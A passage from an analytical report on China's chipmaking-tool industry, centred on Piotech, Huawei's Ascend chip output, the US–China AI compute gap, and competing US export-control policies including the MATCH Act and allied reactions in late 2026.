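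Foreign parts probably account for more of it. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, in breach of US controls. An estimate of what Chinese fabs can make will therefore be much lower than a count of finished Ascends. IDC's figure for the first half of 2025 alone is above the US government's ceiling for the year, so the ceiling was almost certainly too low as a count of finished chips. But the higher count is poor evidence about Chinese toolmakers, because Piotech had no part in making TSMC's dies.

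The forecast of a fall to 300,000 in 2026 was based on a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted in 2025 that Huawei's stock of TSMC dies would run out within nine months, but that SMIC could replace them. It estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that Ascend production would need at most 20,000. HBM was harder to replace. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and in Epoch AI's model Huawei uses up its share during 2026.

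AI chip output still rose. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the forecast for the whole year. Epoch AI's full-year estimate suggests how output grew.

| Ascend model, 2026 | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
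| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

The pessimists were nearly right about HBM, since Chinese supply is enough for only about 240,000 processors, but they didn't foresee that Huawei would design a chip without HBM. That chip, the 950PR, has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei intends it for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less. The total of 1.5 million processors is still an estimate, and Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half of the year to reach it.

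Huawei could sell more AI chips than it can make. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off sales abroad because it didn't have enough chips. Other designers are also competing for SMIC's wafers. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese rival, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

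Chinese toolmakers could begin to make a difference here. The 950PR doesn't have to wait for HBM, so its output depends more on SMIC's wafers and yields. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is also expanding HBM production. SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI put CXMT's HBM production at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. An expansion that large requires many deposition tools. But neither analysis identifies deposition as the shortage or traces any of the extra output to Piotech.

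### A wider gap and heavier use

McGuire, who helped develop US export controls and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress that the controls had widened the West's lead. In 2019 China's most advanced logic process was two generations behind those of TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and by November 2025 it was three behind. China's most advanced process with ample capacity was five behind. He said China still couldn't make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale, and that its best AI chip had a fifth of the processing power of America's best. Under the companies' own plans, that share would fall to 4 per cent by the end of 2027.

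Epoch AI's later figures mostly support this. SMIC's newest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to stay near two until 2030, but the performance gap between finished processors is growing. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak performance of an Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, partly because Nvidia can put more silicon in each package.

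McGuire's explanation is most convincing for EUV, where a Dutch ban has kept a necessary machine out of China since 2019 and no Chinese company can supply one. It's less clear how much the controls on deposition tools added. The rise in Ascend shipments doesn't contradict the explanation, because McGuire also expected China to make more 7-nanometre AI chips, and China can make many more chips while falling further behind in their quality.

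China is also using more domestic AI chips. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 per cent in the first half of 2026, to 678,000, leaving it with 34 per cent of the market compared with Huawei's 28 per cent, according to IDC figures reported by 凤凰网. On 1 December 2026, the AI developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the system produced about 138 tokens, or fragments of text, per second for each request.

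According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), DeepSeek's sample comes from the 950DT, the version of the chip that needs scarce HBM. The sample also concerns running a finished model, which is easier than training one. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after failing to train an earlier model on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on hand. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, draws the same distinction between running and training models for the whole Chinese market. But Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027.

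The difference in scale remains large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put Horinger's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The comparison covers only one site in each country, and Horinger held only about 11 per cent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold, so it doesn't measure the gap between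 the two countries.

### Chips from China and compute for China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million processors for 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what it expects Nvidia to produce. It puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80 per cent, which implies roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the whole country. Some of that production depends on foreign memory.

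Chinese companies can use about as much computing capacity again by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign cloud capacity in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These figures measure the capacity available at a given time, so they aren't strictly comparable with annual production, but rented capacity is clearly too large to leave out.

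IDC also counted 678,000 Nvidia processors in half a year. It doesn't specify the models, or whether the count includes advanced ones such as the B200 and B300. If they were all H200s, which match the H100 in raw calculating speed, they would equal 678,000 H100s, more than three-quarters of Epoch AI's full-year figure for Huawei. Decisions about such imports can easily matter more than anything that happens in Chinese fabs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

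Controls on chipmaking tools do not affect the chips China imports or rents, so its total compute can rise even if those controls work as Washington intended, or fall even if Piotech prospers. In November 2026 Washington moved against both smuggled and rented Nvidia chips (Parekh 2026, *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). If those measures hold, China will have to rely more on chips from its own fabs, and the quality of Chinese tools will matter more to its AI developers.

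## What each side would have Washington do

The growth of Piotech, Naura and other Chinese toolmakers is compatible with at least four policies. The case for each also depends on how fabs, suppliers or allied governments would react, and most of the disagreement is about those reactions.

| Policy | What supporters see in the toolmakers' growth | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Broader controls on tools | Chinese companies fill the few gaps that narrow controls open | They can't fill many gaps at once |
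| Controls on components | Chinese tools still contain foreign parts | Allies also stop selling parts, and Chinese substitutes are poor |
| Controls only on the tools hardest to copy | China has nearly caught up in some steps but not in others | Officials can tell which, and fabs will go back to foreign suppliers |
| Restraint | Rivals take the orders that American companies lose | Fabs would give those orders back |

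### Broader controls on tools

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates threats from the Chinese Communist Party, argued for broader controls in *Selling the Forges of the Future* in October 2025. The committee collected sales data from the five leading foreign toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Together they sold $38 billion of tools and services to China in their 2024 financial years, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China accounted for 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

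The committee takes these sales as evidence that China can't yet replace foreign tools. It also found that restrictions on named buyers leave gaps. It suggests that between 2023 and 2024 Lam may have moved about $900 million of sales away from Chinese companies already under restrictions and sold about $2 billion more to others that Washington restricted later. The committee doesn't accuse Lam of breaking any law.

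It concludes that Washington should control exports of most tools to all of China. If Washington bans only a few types, a Chinese fab can keep running on foreign machines while a Chinese toolmaker develops a missing one, improves it with the fab's feedback and moves on to the next type. A ban on nearly everything would force Chinese toolmakers to replace every type at once, with fewer fabs to test their machines in.

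Piotech depends on such fabs to test its films and buy its tools. A customer can judge a film properly only after the wafer has gone through lithography, etching and many other steps, often on foreign machines. Piotech also needs its few large customers to keep expanding, and a fab that can't get lithography tools has little reason to buy more deposition tools.

The committee wants Washington to control any tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size advanced fabs use, and to normally refuse licences. McGuire endorses the committee's recommendations and estimates that a fab with only Chinese tools probably couldn't make anything better than 90-nanometre chips, a process that dates from 2004. This estimate supports the claim that China can't replace all its foreign tools at once.

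But Chinese fabs would keep the foreign machines they already have. The committee predicts that China's production of advanced chips would "grind to a halt" without the five companies' sales. But McGuire thinks China may be able to maintain its existing 7-nanometre lines for the foreseeable future unless foreign companies also stop servicing them. Fabs that stayed open would have to buy most new deposition tools from Piotech or another Chinese company.

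The House Select Committee has a weaker answer to the argument that controls backfire. It argues that more controls wouldn't change Beijing's plans, because Chinese toolmakers are already a top priority and may be unable to absorb more state money. But the controls seem to have helped these toolmakers mainly by bringing them customers, which the committee itself considers essential to their progress. Its proposal would slow Piotech only if the company lost more orders from fabs that never opened than it gained from fabs that could no longer buy from Lam.

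The committee's main Chinese examples are SiCarrier, a toolmaker that works closely with Huawei, and ACM Research, which sold tools to a chipmaker with operations in the United States. Piotech appears in neither the report's text nor its 133 notes. SiCarrier has an unusual advantage because the Shenzhen government body that owns it also owns fabs full of foreign machines, and the committee expects SiCarrier to learn from those machines. Piotech isn't part of that group, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to it.

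Allen, who doubts that the controls caused the toolmakers' growth, also warns against half measures, which he thinks bring most of the drawbacks of controls and few of the benefits. A limited ban can frighten fabs into trying Chinese tools while leaving them able to make advanced chips. Someone who thinks a full ban is unrealistic could use this reasoning to argue for fewer controls.

The committee and McGuire would also make fabs around the world choose between American and Chinese tools. Piotech has no foreign sales to lose yet, but some Chinese fabs still buy American machines legally, and they would have to give up either those machines or Piotech's.

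### Controls on components

CSET argued in 2021, before the country-wide controls, that access to foreign components was speeding up Chinese toolmakers. A company that can buy a proven vacuum pump or power supply can assign its engineers to the parts that make its tool different. The House Select Committee found that toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies.

Washington has only partly cut off Chinese toolmakers' supply of foreign components. Most large Chinese toolmakers, including Piotech, are on the Entity List, but McGuire told Congress that allied governments haven't restricted exports to them. Allied controls cover only components specially designed for tools that those governments restrict country-wide. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from several vendors,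 so a Chinese toolmaker that loses an American part could fit a Japanese one without redesigning the machine.

McGuire wants the Commerce Department to apply its "Footnote 5" foreign direct product rule to every Chinese toolmaker and to suspend the exemption for allied countries until they match US controls. Adding that footnote to Piotech's listing and suspending the exemption would extend the ban on American parts to most Japanese and European parts that contain a chip.

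A ban on components would hurt Piotech more directly than a ban on selling tools to fabs, which removes its foreign rivals. It could stop Piotech from building anything at all, since one missing power supply can hold up a whole machine.

The damage from closing the Japanese route would depend on where Piotech's parts now come from, and the company doesn't publish a breakdown by country. If Japanese parts kept its supply stable after the Entity List decision, closing that route could hurt Piotech much more than the original listing did. The effect would be smaller or slower if Chinese parts or stockpiles kept its supply stable instead.

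Component controls could also backfire by helping Chinese component makers. YMTC had a reason to try Piotech's tools when it feared losing American ones, and Piotech would have the same reason to try a Chinese power supply. The committee accepts that Chinese toolmakers would respond by developing more components at home. Its case depends on this taking a long time, but neither it nor McGuire estimates how long.

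### Controls only on the hardest tools

In October 2024, SemiAnalysis recommended a more selective approach that would let Western companies compete where Chinese rivals are close and restrict the remaining tools jointly with allies. Banning a foreign tool does little harm to a Chinese fab that can buy a domestic one nearly as good, and it gives the Chinese toolmaker a market. A ban hurts the fab much more if no good Chinese tool exists, and it gives Chinese toolmakers few immediate sales.

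In September 2023, SemiAnalysis declared that US sanctions had failed, but a year later it still wanted joint restrictions. These positions are compatible, since a control can fail because it covers the wrong tools or leaves out allied suppliers. Anyone who quotes only the 2023 verdict as a reason to lift controls omits the firm's later position.

The case for restrictions would differ across Piotech's products. Its gains at YMTC suggest that Chinese PECVD tools are close enough to American ones that Applied Materials and Lam should be allowed to compete with them. Joint restrictions would make more sense for atomic layer deposition tools, because Chinese companies have barely entered the world market for them. A single rule for all deposition tools would not account for this difference.

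The House Select Committee's own proposal includes a version of this idea. It would allow licences for 300-millimetre tools only where a Chinese company already makes a comparable tool in substantial quantity. Once Piotech made a tool in such quantity, its American rivals could get licences to sell comparable ones.

American suppliers might not win all their customers back, because a fab that expects Washington to change the list again may keep avoiding them, as YMTC did even before the controls reached it. Still, Lam's recent growth in China suggests that many fabs buy American tools when they can. The policy would probably work better on fabs that mainly want the better machine than on those frightened by YMTC's experience.

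### The case for restraint

American toolmakers and their supporters in Congress argue that lost Chinese sales leave less money for research, while Chinese and other foreign competitors take the market. Some of the best evidence that competitors are taking the market comes from the House Select Committee. From 2022 to 2024, the three American companies' combined sales to Chinese buyers already under US restrictions fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold such buyers $1.23 billion of equipment and ASML sold them $2.98 billion.

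None of the three American companies makes lithography tools, so ASML's lithography sales didn't come at their expense, but Tokyo Electron competes with them directly. The committee calls for controls that bind Tokyo Electron as tightly as Lam, while supporters of restraint would rather give Lam more freedom to sell. Either policy would narrow the gap between the two companies, but the first would reduce the supply of tools to Chinese fabs and the second would increase it.

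SemiAnalysis used the companies' own accounts to answer the claim about research budgets, and the committee's later data also show little sign of a shortage of money. The five foreign toolmakers' sales in China rose by two-thirds in the two years after 2022. Some of the companies told the committee that this was unusual, because customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023 and the companies had therefore shipped Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. Toolmakers have also told Reinsch and colleagues that their Chinese sales would have grown more without the controls. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that any company cut its research.

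Executives themselves have sometimes played down China's importance. In late 2022 ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that excluding China from growth wouldn't much change the company's picture for 2030, because the fabs "would be built somewhere else". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said much the same about customers' investment. This reasoning applies better to ASML than to Applied Materials or Lam. If a Chinese fab opens anyway and fills its deposition line with Piotech tools, Applied Materials won't necessarily make up the lost sales at fabs in Taiwan or Texas.

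China has also become a larger part of these companies' business since 2022. JPMorgan estimates that the tool controls now before Congress would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 per cent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). That is a serious loss, but only half the share of sales that ASML now makes in China, which is roughly 20 per cent.

The case for restraint also depends on American companies winning back orders from Chinese toolmakers. If Beijing kept its reported purchasing mandates, those companies might regain much less business than they had lost.

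### Bills and rules in December 2026

Congress has taken up the issue partly because the Trump administration did little to change controls on chips and chipmaking tools. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports no substantive update to them since December 2024. The MATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to list the tools that China can't make in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's, and the fabs and other facilities that need tighter controls. The department would then have to press allies to adopt matching rules. If negotiations failed, it would have to expand the foreign direct product rule to cover the allies' tools, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains.

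Representative Baumgartner introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April 2026. The bill is best known for its effect on lithography, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as primary targets. A definition near the end of the bill is a greater threat to Piotech, because its "covered facilities" include those of any toolmaker headquartered in China. The bill's opening statement also names Piotech as one of 15 companies that warrant comprehensive controls, but that statement has no legal force.

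Under this version, the United States would seek to stop allies exporting any "applicable item" to a covered facility. The term includes foreign goods with any controlled American content, and goods containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology. Most electronic components contain such a chip, so a Japanese power supply shipped to Shenyang would almost certainly count, though a simple mechanical part might not.

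The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's meeting on 22 April, drops the company names but still includes Chinese toolmakers' facilities. It gives allies 240 days to act, up from 150, and replaces a policy of denying licences with a presumption of denial. It also lists components for officials to review, including two that matter for plasma deposition, Piotech's main business: radio-frequency generators, which supply the energy for the plasma, and impedance matching networks, which help that energy reach it.

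Senator Ricketts introduced another version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. It names five chipmakers but no toolmakers, though it declares that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components. A Chinese tool would count as "comparable" only if advanced chipmakers outside China, after considering cost, speed, reliability and precision, were indifferent between it and the market leader's tool or preferred it. A Piotech tool that is good enough for YMTC could easily fail that test, and controls on its foreign rivals would then stay in place.

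On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the MATCH Act and two chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval negotiators needed. They had settled on 150 days for allies and softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but wouldn't be banned outright. If Washington grants that permission freely, China will find it easier to maintain the existing lines that McGuire wants to degrade. Congress expected to hold its final vote before the year-end recess, 葉 reports.

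Congressional leaders had not released the defence bill by 4 December. The House language on Chinese toolmakers matters more to Piotech than the compromise on servicing. If the final bill keeps that language, Piotech could lose much of its remaining foreign supply; otherwise, the MATCH Act might mainly restrict Piotech's competitors and customers.

The other two bills concern finished chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported AI chips. Neither would directly restrict Piotech, but both could increase demand for Chinese chips, and for the tools that make them, by making foreign chips scarcer in China.

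Commerce's affiliates rule could also affect Piotech. Published in September 2025, it extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by a listed company. Commerce suspended the rule for one year that November, after a trade truce with Beijing. If Piotech completes its planned purchase of a majority stake in Wuxi Shangji, the rule would, when in force, end Wuxi Shangji's unlicensed access to American parts.

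### The allies' response

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" in early December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. A week earlier his foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected, saying that allies should agree on controls through consultation. 葉 reports that a senior European official said the White House had described the bill as purely an initiative of Congress.

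Japan could matter more to Piotech than the Netherlands, because Japanese companies may still sell components to Chinese toolmakers. If Tokyo stopped those sales, Piotech would probably have to rely much more on Chinese parts, even if the Dutch refused to change their lithography rules.
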